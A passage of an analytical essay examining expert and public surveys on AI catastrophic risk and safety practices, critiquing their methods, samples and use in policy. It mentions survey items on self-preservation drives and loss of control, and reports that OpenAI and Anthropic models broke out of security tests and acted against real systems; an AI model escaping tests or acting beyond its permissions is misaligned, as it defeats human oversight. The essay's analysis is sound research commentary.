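| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
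| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups differed most on whether people exaggerate catastrophic risks and whether they could simply switch off a dangerous system. They barely differed on the value of safety work, and industry respondents were slightly less likely than safety researchers to consider it a waste of time.

Across all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who thinks the warnings are exaggerated may still think the remaining risk deserves attention, which helps explain how the groups can support similar precautions while disagreeing about the danger.

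The safety researchers' averages probably come from only seven people. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 respondents, of whom eight would be safety researchers, but all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, so one of the eight probably didn't rate the statements. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship programme, which also funded the study. The largest gaps between groups are still too big to be due to chance. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers and academics are about 3.6 standard errors apart, assuming that answers within each group varied as much as in the whole sample. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, and seven people, mostly from one programme, cannot represent safety researchers as a whole.

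### Does knowledge cause the concern?

Field found that people who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was negatively correlated (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

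The correlation is weak, however. Squaring it gives 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The seven safety researchers also contribute to the pattern, since they tend to know the terms and to be worried. Their average was so low that none of them can have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still only about half the figure for people who did not know the term, so the pattern probably exists among other researchers too.

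Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is much the same idea. Some of those who didn't know the term had evidently met the argument under another name or worked it out for themselves.

A correlation cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or worried people read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary. Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on this. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article on AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

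Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the contrasting passages had similar effects. This is evidence against the idea that most sceptics would change their minds as soon as they saw the case for concern. It is only weak evidence about the effect of spending months working through objections, because each passage took less than five minutes to read. The sample was also small, with only 87people, or about 22 per passage, reaching the last part of the survey.

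The AI Impacts data are also evidence against a simple effect of exposure. Grace's team asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. If thinking about the subject greatly increased concern, their median should have been lower than the sample's. The test is rough, because many people choose round numbers such as 5%, and because people can think about social impacts without reading safety research.

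Specialists who presumably know the main arguments also reach very different conclusions. In Bensinger's survey, the median estimate of the risk from AI not doing what its deployers intended was 70% among respondents at MIRI and 26% among those at OpenAI. Knowledge alone cannot explain that difference, but the two organisations may attract people with different views, or colleagues may influence one another.

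### Do worried people become specialists?

Self-selection is likely, because people rarely devote a career to a danger they don't believe in, but there is little direct evidence of it. The best illustration comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the event, held at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median for the machine learning authors and higher than in either survey of specialists.

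People who chose to attend apparently tended to give high estimates, even though attending required no expertise. But they may already have read the arguments, so knowledge could still have affected their estimates. The question was also worded slightly differently, respondents chose from ranges instead of giving a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the AI Impacts survey.

If worried researchers were more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, the true gap between specialists and other researchers would be wider than it looks. Some critics also suspect that the survey's questions inflate concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their point that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, some of whom had supported campaigns about existential risk.

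AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that it paid respondents to encourage a wide range of people to take part, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so safety specialists can only have been a small part of the sample. The median was the same among people who had thought little about the subject, which is good evidence that the 5% figure did not come from people who were already worried about AI. This does not answer the criticism of the questions, since everyone saw similar ones.

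### Wording and expectations about speed

Small changes in wording can affect answers as much as a respondent's profession does. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when they would be able to do so for every *occupation*. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 69 years later, in 2116, for occupations. Wording could therefore easily explain the gap between a 10% and a 5% chance of catastrophe in separate surveys. It does not explain Field's results, because everyone in that survey rated the same statements.

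Some of the disagreement may stem from different views of how fast AI will improve. Field's safety researchers were much more likely than the others to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and less likely to dismiss it as too far away to worry about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that the risk of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe would be five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because society would have less time to adapt.

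Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, machine learning researchers moved their forecast of when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047, but their answers on existential risk stayed similar. Expectations about the speed of AI progress may therefore explain less of the gap than the forecasting study suggests.

None of these surveys followed the same people over several years. Researchers could separate the effects of knowledge and self-selection by surveying machine learning students before they encounter AI safety and again later. Self-selection would explain much of the gap if the future specialists were already more worried than their classmates at the start. If their views diverged only after they studied the subject, the arguments or the influence of new colleagues would be a better explanation.

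## What does near-unanimous agreement show when costs are left out?

When Schuett and colleagues asked 51 specialists about 50 safety practices in 2023, they did not mention what any practice would cost or how long it would hold up a release. A common objection is that agreement given under these conditions reveals little about what the respondents would choose if they couldn't have everything. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

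1. The statements were abstract, so each respondent could picture a version of the practice that they liked.
2. Agreeing cost nothing, because no statement came with a price or a delay.
3. No practice competed with another, so a respondent could agree with all 50.
4. Someone who agrees on these terms has not revealed what they would give up for any practice. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of what they would choose when money, staff or time runs short.

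### How well the premises hold

The top-rated statement was that developers should take "extensive measures" to identify, analyse and evaluate risks before deploying powerful models. A respondent would have had to favour modest measures or none to disagree. Another highly rated statement was that developers should establish "appropriate safety restrictions". Someone who thinks a restriction goes too far can call it inappropriate and still agree with the statement. A person who wants to keep the public away from powerful models and a person who wants a light content filter could both have strongly agreed.

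Such wording doesn't explain all the agreement. "Appropriate" also appears in two of the less popular statements, on registering large training runs with an appropriate state actor (1.06) and notifying appropriate state actors before deployment (0.90). There it describes the recipient of the information, and a respondent still has to accept that a government should get it. The statements on third-party audits and red teaming contain no such word, and 98% of respondents agreed with both. They are abstract in a different way, because they don't specify how long the outsiders get, what they may see or whether the developer has to act on what they find.

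The statements gave no prices or delays, but some of the practices are obviously costly. Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed that developers should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Forty-nine agreed that a significant fraction of employees should work on safety "rather than capabilities", which is an explicit trade-off. But at a developer with 2,000 technical staff, "a significant fraction" could mean 200 people or 1,000.

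The premise about competition is plainly true of the questionnaire but less clearly true of the companies. A board risk committee costs little, and a developer with billions of dollars in revenue can afford both that and audits. Practices compete when they need the same scarce resource, such as weeks before a release, experienced security engineers or computing power. The objection is strongest for those practices and weak for the cheap ones.

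### Ratings at the top of the scale

At the average agreement of 85.2%, a respondent who rated all 50 practices would endorse about 43. Because 20 of the practices were optional to rate, respondents rated about 45 each and agreed with about 38. A company deciding where to start would get little help from a list of 38 recommendations.

The scale also stopped at "strongly agree". For 11 of the 50 practices, at least three quarters of respondents chose that answer. Someone who strongly favoured both audits and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), but thought audits mattered ten times as much, had no way to record the difference.

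The ceiling effect makes the order of the top-rated practices unreliable. Risk assessment before deployment averaged 1.90 (standard error 0.05), and third-party audits averaged 1.80 (standard error 0.07). If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.05² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.09, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.10 about a quarter of the time. The same people rated both practices, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but their two sets of answers would need a high correlation (about 0.75) for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

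By the same rough test, the top practice's score can't be distinguished from any of the next nine, but it is clearly higher than the scores at the bottom of the list, such as the 0.44 for notifying other developers. The ratings can therefore be used to tell popular practices from those with weaker support, but not to rank the popular ones.

### Two outside evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the 2023 paper in May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly and considered it valuable for policy, and disclose that the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest.

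The evaluator in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) wrote that a key limitation was how hard it is to infer real-world implementation from abstract agreement. The evaluator thought the survey's statements mostly captured agreement in principle and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if they significantly delayed product releases. The second evaluator similarly wrote that agreement with a practice could mean many different things.

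The survey doesn't show whether respondents would accept delays for audits. They supported pausing development, but only after a developer had found something dangerous. An audit delays every powerful model, including the harmless ones, and a respondent could reasonably accept a long pause in a rare emergency but not a three-month delay before each release.

The evaluations also challenged one of the paper's recommendations. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest developers need to improve their risk management, particularly their risk governance, meaning the committees and officers who oversee risk. They advised developers to seriously consider an internal audit team, a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and a tailored enterprise risk management system. One evaluator could accept the advice but found it hard to see how it followed from the results.

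The advice depends on the claims that developers should have these structures and that they lacked them. Most respondents agreed with the first claim, but the researchers based the second on public information, not on the survey. Together, the claims show a gap between what respondents wanted and what companies seemed to have.

The ratings don't establish that this gap deserved special attention. Schuett and colleagues named it as one of three noteworthy areas for developers, alongside audits and dangerous capability evaluations, yet the four structures scored between 1.00 and 1.39, no higher than the average practice. When respondents approve almost everything on a list, any practice that companies haven't adopted will look like a gap. The researchers had to use their own judgement of importance to choose which gap to stress.

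### "A feature, not a bug"

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and they acknowledged that respondents might have answered differently if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. But they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to find practices with broad support, which others could then make concrete and turn into standards or laws. They thought a single survey could not do that work.

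The survey can reasonably be used to set an agenda, because respondents were free to disagree and did so on some statements. If a sizeable group of these specialists had thought audits were useless or harmful, the results would have shown it. A standards body that consults similar people can therefore skip debating whether audits belong on its list and start with how to conduct them.

The defence doesn't apply to decisions about how much to spend. Someone who strongly agrees with audits could have in mind a two-week test costing $200,000 or a six-month investigation costing $20 million. People who agree on audits in general may also disagree about the details, as happened in the later survey on thresholds when a statement allowed unaccredited auditors.

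The paper goes further than its defence allows when its summary of policy implications suggests that US regulators and legislators could use the findings to *prioritise* different interventions. The findings could help them put audits ahead of notifying rival developers, because those scores are far apart, but not choose between audits and security, which is a more likely dilemma.

### Three good ideas and one budget

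Suppose a developer has $30 million a year for new safety work and asks ten specialists about three practices. All ten strongly agree with each one.

| Practice | Yearly cost | Total agreement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | $12 million | 100% | 2.00 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | $20 million | 100% | 2.00 |
| Monitoring how customers use models | $10 million | 100% | 2.00 |
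| All three | $42 million | | |

The three practices together cost $12 million more than the developer has. It can afford monitoring and audits ($22 million) or monitoring and security ($30 million), but not audits and security ($32 million). It therefore has to choose between audits and security, which have identical ratings.

If the developer now asks the specialists to choose, seven might pick security and three might pick audits. They already had those preferences, but the agreement scale couldn't record them. The developer could also cut the audits to $10 million, which would leave enough for security but nothing for monitoring. The developer can't tell from the ratings whether a $10 million audit is nearly as good as a $12 million one or misses the most important checks.

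The specialists might reply that the budget is too small and that the developer should find another $12 million. That is a fair answer, and unanimous approval gives it some weight. But a budget that covers three practices may not cover 43, and more money can't add weeks before a release.

### Limited choice and ranking

The simplest remedy is to limit how many items people can pick, as Uuk and colleagues did by asking for ten measures out of 27. A ranking goes further because respondents also have to order their choices. Ojanen and colleagues included ranking questions in their study of European AI governance.

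The February 2025 ranking by civil society organisations is a clearer test. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a consultation had already judged all ten measures valuable, so an agreement scale would probably have produced ten high scores. In the ranking, first place earned ten points, second place nine, and so on. Average scores ran from 7.25 for legally binding red lines to 3.16 for regular high-level AI summits. Independent audits came second (6.52), crisis management third (5.98) and whistleblower protection fourth (5.27).

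The organisers described higher scores as a sign of stronger consensus, but a ranking score is an average and can hide a split, just as mean agreement can. The average score was 4.9 points per measure rather than the 5.5 that complete rankings would have produced, so some organisations also seem to have left measures unranked, which counted as zero. A low score could therefore mean that organisations ranked a measure near the bottom or that many didn't rank it.

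Ranking 50 practices would be tedious, and people are bad at ordering the middle of a long list. Best-worst scaling avoids both problems. The researcher shows a respondent four practices and asks which is the most important and which the least, then repeats this with other sets of four. Each answer settles five of the six possible comparisons within a set, because the best practice beats the other three and the worst also loses to the two in the middle. Twenty-five sets are enough to show every practice twice. A simple score for each practice is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it.

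Respondents can't strongly agree with everything in best-worst scaling, so it avoids the usual ceiling effect. But its scores are only relative. The lowest-scoring practice might still be well worth doing, so researchers would also need to ask whether each practice is worth its cost. No published survey seems to have used best-worst scaling on AI policy.

### Dividing a budget

Another approach is to give people 100 points or a sum of money to divide among the items. Their answers show how much more they value one item than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

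Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, adopted this format after open-ended questions produced too little disagreement. The team, most of it at Google DeepMind, was testing AI agents that represent people in policy discussions. When agents for simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI systems, every group in 1,000 discussions agreed at the earliest possible point. The team then switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another, and outcomes varied more. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

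The simulated people may have agreed readily because language models tend to be agreeable, so the result is only suggestive evidence about human experts. Still, the same kind of participant looked unanimous in one format and divided in the other.

Asking people to divide a budget also lets us measure disagreement as a share of the money. Anthis and colleagues added up the differences between two allocations and halved the total. If one person wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half of their sum is 20, so the group has put 20% of the money where that person didn't want it.

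The team then had 746 members of the US public divide budgets before and after each of three kinds of discussion. When people took part directly, they moved an average of 15.4% of the money. Their first answers may therefore not have been settled preferences, although some of the movement may have come from people not remembering their earlier numbers exactly. The percentages also don't show what the money would buy. Someone might give security 40% because they think it is important or because they think it is expensive.

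### Comparing whole proposals

In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare complete proposals whose features vary at random, so the researcher can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 members of the public in seven countries. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally.

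Respondents both rated the proposals and chose between them. On the seven-point rating scale, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint, so someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that people would accept almost any kind of regulation. When choosing, respondents picked proposals that favoured safety roughly 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps on who should be in charge and at what level were about a quarter as large.

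The choices also differed by country. Respondents in China preferred national regulation to international regulation, while those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by companies to government control. These are the public's views, and "safety over innovation" is itself an abstract trade-off, but researchers could use the same method with specialists and more specific features.

### Putting a delay or a price in the question

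To answer the evaluator's question about audits, researchers could ask whether respondents would support an audit that delayed each release by two weeks, two months or six months. The answers would show how long the delay has to be before support drops. With a sample of only 51, it would be better to ask each person about all three delays. Splitting the sample into three groups of 17, one for each delay, would give each group's result a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

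A conjoint experiment could include delay as a feature. Suppose adding an audit makes respondents 20 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, and each month of delay makes them 5 percentage points less likely. On average, they would then accept about four months of delay in return for an audit.

Some surveys of specialists have partly accounted for costs. Rethink Priorities and O'Brien and colleagues attached a sum of money to each item but didn't give respondents an overall budget. Funding all 53 goals at $5 million a year each would have cost $265 million a year, and funding all 105 research areas at $10 million each over two years would have cost $1.05 billion. Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers whether faster or slower AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and the researchers were divided. Because that question was about speed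 in general, the answers can't show how much delay respondents would accept for a particular safeguard.

*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024) uses a more elaborate method, in which agreement has a price and respondents must spend exactly a fixed budget. Suppose two questions have scales from 0 to 10, a point on the first costs 1, a point on the second costs 2, and the budget is 12. A respondent could answer 10 and 1, 4 and 4, or 0 and 6, but not 10 and 10. By repeating the questions at different prices, the researcher can estimate the respondent's ideal pair of answers and how much each answer matters to them.

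Seror tried this on 469 people in France, with two questions about policy priorities and 19 sets of prices. On average, 82% of a person's answers were consistent with a single ideal pair. That is encouraging, but a method that takes 19 rounds for two questions would be impractical for a list of 50 practices. The prices are also artificial, so the method measures how people weigh one answer against another, not how many dollars or weeks they would give up. It would suit a shortlist, such as audits and security in the invented budget above.

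Questions about delays and prices need realistic figures. Many specialists don't know how long a thorough audit takes or what it costs to protect model weights from a government's hackers, and a wrong figure in the question would distort their answers. Developers' staff know more but have an interest in overstating the figures for rules they dislike. Researchers could collect estimates from both developers and outside auditors, then ask specialists to choose under each set. If the specialists made the same choices either way, the uncertainty would matter less.

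## Do the surveyed specialists form too narrow a community?

A common criticism of these surveys is that the respondents are too alike. Many share employers, funders and assumptions about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately. This criticism applies fairly well to the 2023 survey of safety practices. Even so, people from other fields, including US national security officials, also want independent testing of AI models, though they differ more from AI safety specialists on which measures should come first.

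### Why independence matters

Averaging separate judgments tends to cancel people's individual mistakes but not the mistakes they share. Suppose all respondents' errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of *n* respondents is then only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 51 respondents are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones, and with 0.3 they are equivalent to about three. Inviting more people from the same circle hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.1, 500 respondents are equivalent to 9.8 independent ones, and no number is equivalent to more than ten.

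Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety specialists. The members of a close community may agree because they are right. Structural engineers learn from the same textbooks, but few people distrust their judgment for that reason. Critics therefore have to show that the specialists' shared assumptions are doubtful, or that informed outsiders disagree with them.

The formula also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether audits prevent accidents. How much risk society should accept is partly a question of values. On that question, even a well-informed sample is a problem if it is narrow, because it leaves out other people's values.

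### Who answered in 2023

Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at frontier developers, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. Schuett and colleagues printed the names of the 33 who gave permission. Of these, eleven were at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an affiliation. Some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked at those three companies, but the "developer" results could largely reflect Google DeepMind. The 11 were also not typical of its staff, since several, such as Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, are alignment researchers.

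Other names on the list also suggest a closely connected group. Two respondents worked at Open Philanthropy, and one worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. Another respondent was Toby Ord, a founder of the effective altruism movement. But the list also includes people from Harvard University, the Brookings Institution and the AI company Hugging Face.

One evaluator for The Unjournal warned that the sample may overrepresent people already inclined to endorse strict safety norms, and pointed to the large share of respondents who work for AI developers. That share could bias the results in either direction. People who do safety work at a company probably favour safety practices, but they may hesitate to restrict their employer. Developers' staff were less supportive than others of pausing and of notifying governments.

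The other evaluator, worried that developers' staff were approving their own companies' practices, suggested publishing criteria for which statements to include.

However, shared employers can't explain the highest scores. On each of the seven practices with 98% agreement, at least 25 of the 26 people who didn't work at developers agreed.

### The worst case for the missing answers

The invitation list leaned towards people the researchers knew, and 41 of the 92 people invited did not respond. The table shows how much lower support would be if all 41 had disagreed, and how much lower if they had agreed half as often as the respondents did.

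| Practice | Respondents who agreed | Share of respondents | Share of all 92 if the other 41 disagreed | Share of all 92 if the other 41 agreed half as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 50 | 98% | 54% | 76% |
| A significant share of staff on safety | 49 | 96% | 53% | 75% |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 47 | 92% | 51% | 72% |
| Military-grade security | 45 | 88% | 49% | 69% |
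| Notifying a government body before deployment | 37 | 73% | 40% | 56% |

Even in the worst case, a majority of those invited would support audits. That case is also far-fetched, because people ignore surveys for many reasons besides disagreement. But the calculation covers only the people who were invited. Critics think the missing experts are those whom the researchers didn't know or didn't consider experts, and the calculation puts no limit on how much their answers might have differed.

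### The same names behind several surveys

Jonas Schuett co-wrote the 2020 survey of existential risk scenarios and led both the 2023 survey and the thresholds survey. Noemi Dreksler worked on the 2023 survey and the 2024 survey of 27 measures. Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey of policy goals, and its employee Luke Muehlhauser answered the 2023 survey a few months later. Michael Aird, who ran the survey of policy goals, gave Schuett's team suggestions on its paper. Risto Uuk, who led the 2024 survey, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and later paid for the national security survey described below.

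These overlaps probably affect the questions more than the answers. A practice that nobody in the circle has thought of won't appear in any of the surveys, and one that appears in several may be there because a later team copied it from an earlier one. The original list in 2023 omitted citizens' assemblies and disclosure of working conditions, and respondents had to suggest both.

The criticism is strongest for surveys that recruited mainly from one community, such as AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers and the 2026 survey of summit attendees. Rethink Priorities deliberately chose people with a long-term focus, so its results weren't meant to represent everyone who works on AI policy. The 272-person Delphi study had more independent origins, with university organisers, bank funding and an international panel.

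### What critics of the field argue

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of AI safety as a community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their view, these activities hold together overlapping groups of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Their example is an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads about the dangers of superintelligence, takes a job building language models and keeps reading safety research on the same forums.

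People who follow such a path end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, so a survey can draw from all three sectors, as the 2023 survey did, and still reach mostly one community. That community's epistemic norms matter too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), in summarising Ahmed's study, highlights the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers document and share their work so that outsiders can challenge it.

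Shared funding also connects the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Transformer discloses in the article that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that effective altruist funders try to redraw the boundaries of expert communities. Survey researchers often identify experts by their publications and jobs, so a funder that pays for both has some influence over who counts as an expert, even if it never contacts the researchers.

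Transformer's account of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows how a narrow community could affect the popular practice of third-party auditing. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and it has hired people from funders and recruiters linked to effective altruism. Specialists who support third-party audits may be supporting work that their own colleagues would do, and the auditors may be less independent than "third-party" suggests. These ties are a reason to set rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, but they do not show that audits are useless.

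Some of the sharpest criticism comes from AI ethics, a field that concentrates on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement that had gained alarming influence over AI research. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced much of the motivation for building AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, on a page published by her research institute, DAIR. They group the beliefs involved under the acronym "TESCREAL". Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. This dispute has limited bearing on how to judge a survey, because the origins of a belief don't determine whether testing a model before release is a good idea.

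*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that more than 80% of research collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that a few authors provide most of the links between the two. If the fields were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about half of collaborations would stay within one field. Safety researchers who survey people they know will therefore reach few ethicists. A survey of ethicists alone would have a similar problem, because AI ethics is also closed by this measure.

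### The replies

One reply is that the field used to be tiny. Transformer notes that AI safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, so it is no surprise that they know one another. Schuett and colleagues defended their invitation list on similar grounds. This explains why the sample is narrow and answers the charge that the survey's researchers hand-picked friends to get a result, but it doesn't make the respondents' judgements more independent.

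Another reply is that most people with direct experience of frontier models work for the companies that build them, because training such a model takes more computing power than universities can afford. A survey that excluded these employees would miss much of what is known about, for example, how a developer tests a model before release. That is a good reason to ask them whether a practice is workable, but a weaker reason for them to supply half the responses on what their employers should have to do.

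The community is also less uniform than its critics sometimes suggest. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed effective altruists and AI safety researchers and found that they openly disagreed over whether AI risk deserved priority over global poverty. AI safety researchers also differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. When people who disagree about the danger support the same precaution, a shared belief in imminent disaster can't fully explain their agreement.

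### National security practitioners in 2026

One way to test the criticism is to survey people whose careers began outside the community. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The institute sent 350 invitations and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Respondents received $150 for completing a questionnaire of more than 70 questions, and 16 of them did so in an interview.

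Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Among those, 47% had served in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 21% in the intelligence community. They included retired generals and former under secretaries.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
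| Testing and evaluation are effective against catastrophic AI risk | 74% |
| Technical safeguards are effective against it | 69% |
| The US should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% |
| AI should not kill without human authorisation | 56% |
| Using AI for mass surveillance should be a red line | 52% |
| Development of highly autonomous, general-purpose AI should have priority | 10% |

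"Effective" here means a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Elsewhere in the study, the figures for testing and technical safeguards are 79% and 74%, perhaps because those exclude people who answered "unsure". Testing comes first either way. In written answers, respondents complained that the government can't test AI systems itself and has to trust companies' claims.

On development speed, 38% of respondents wanted a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Respondents rated international coordination the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, though more than a third were extremely concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI.

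Their worries differed from those typical of AI safety. When asked for the top three threats to national security, 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, while 39% included people gradually ceding control to AI. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. By contrast, the median safety researcher in 2020 gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, although that question covered more outcomes and had no time limit. One security practitioner wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

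Yet the same group gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2050, so most respondents evidently thought AI could escape human control without causing deaths on that scale.

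The study reports that 61% of respondents put the risk of such a catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents 34 people, or 31% of the sample. Of those 34, 25 clearly thought the risk was too high. The other nine chose the same range for both answers, such as 1% to 5%, so their exact estimates could have been slightly below their limits.

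The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), nevertheless attributes the view to a majority of national security experts. It also presents the 33% median probability of losing control as the share of respondents who expected it. It reports that 93% favoured "mandatory regulations" on AI cyber risks, but in the full study these were 39 of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, and they favoured some kind of standard. Only 26% chose mandatory federal requirements for all sectors.

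### How independent was that group?

The respondents provided less of an outside check than their careers suggest. The institute recruited them through professional networks and other respondents' recommendations, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies AI risk and helped develop the questions. The funder, the Future of Life Institute, runs a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

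The communities also overlap. Jason Matheny, who answered the 2023 survey as a member of RAND, had earlier been a White House national security official. Still, most of the 111 worked for government rather than AI companies or effective altruist funders, and they worried mainly about foreign adversaries. Their support for testing is therefore better evidence than another survey of alignment researchers would be. They also answered before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, in late July, that their models had broken out of security tests and acted against real systems, so those incidents can't have influenced their answers.

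### Which findings hold up outside the field

Support for having someone other than the developer examine a model is the most consistent finding across the different groups. The OECD-based panel gave its highest score to outside verification of thresholds, and most of the 2024 survey's experts from outside AI safety put third-party audits in their top ten. The security practitioners' answers fit this pattern, but they rated testing in general and wanted the government to be able to do it, while the 2023 statement was about audits that developers commission.

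Other groups are also reluctant to leave the rules to companies. The OECD-based panel strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone, and most respondents to the European Policy Delphi rejected self-regulation. The 272-person panel held both developers and governments responsible for most risks, but it didn't rate specific safety practices, so its results can't confirm the 2023 list.

Priorities depend more on who answers. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, about half of the experts outside AI safety put risk assessment before development in their top ten, but it would have looked like a low priority if only AI safety experts had been asked. Support for compute thresholds also depends on who answers, since private-sector respondents to the thresholds survey were slightly against using them to select models for scrutiny.

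Fewer groups of specialists have been asked about pausing development. The OECD-based panel supported a pause when a model crosses a red line, but the national security survey included no comparable question, and its respondents were almost evenly divided between prioritizing speed and prioritizing safety. No one has asked a large group of AI ethics researchers, or safety engineers from aviation and nuclear power, about all 50 practices from 2023.

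## How have these surveys been used in lawmaking?

People who ran the surveys have helped to write AI rules, but there is little sign that rule-makers relied on the surveys. The survey of 50 practices and the 2024 survey of 27 measures each had a co-author who was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. The UK government's 2023 paper on frontier safety does not cite the survey of 50 practices in its footnotes, and California's 2025 policy report lists neither survey among its references.

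### From company practice to law

Schuett and colleagues described a simple route from practice to law:

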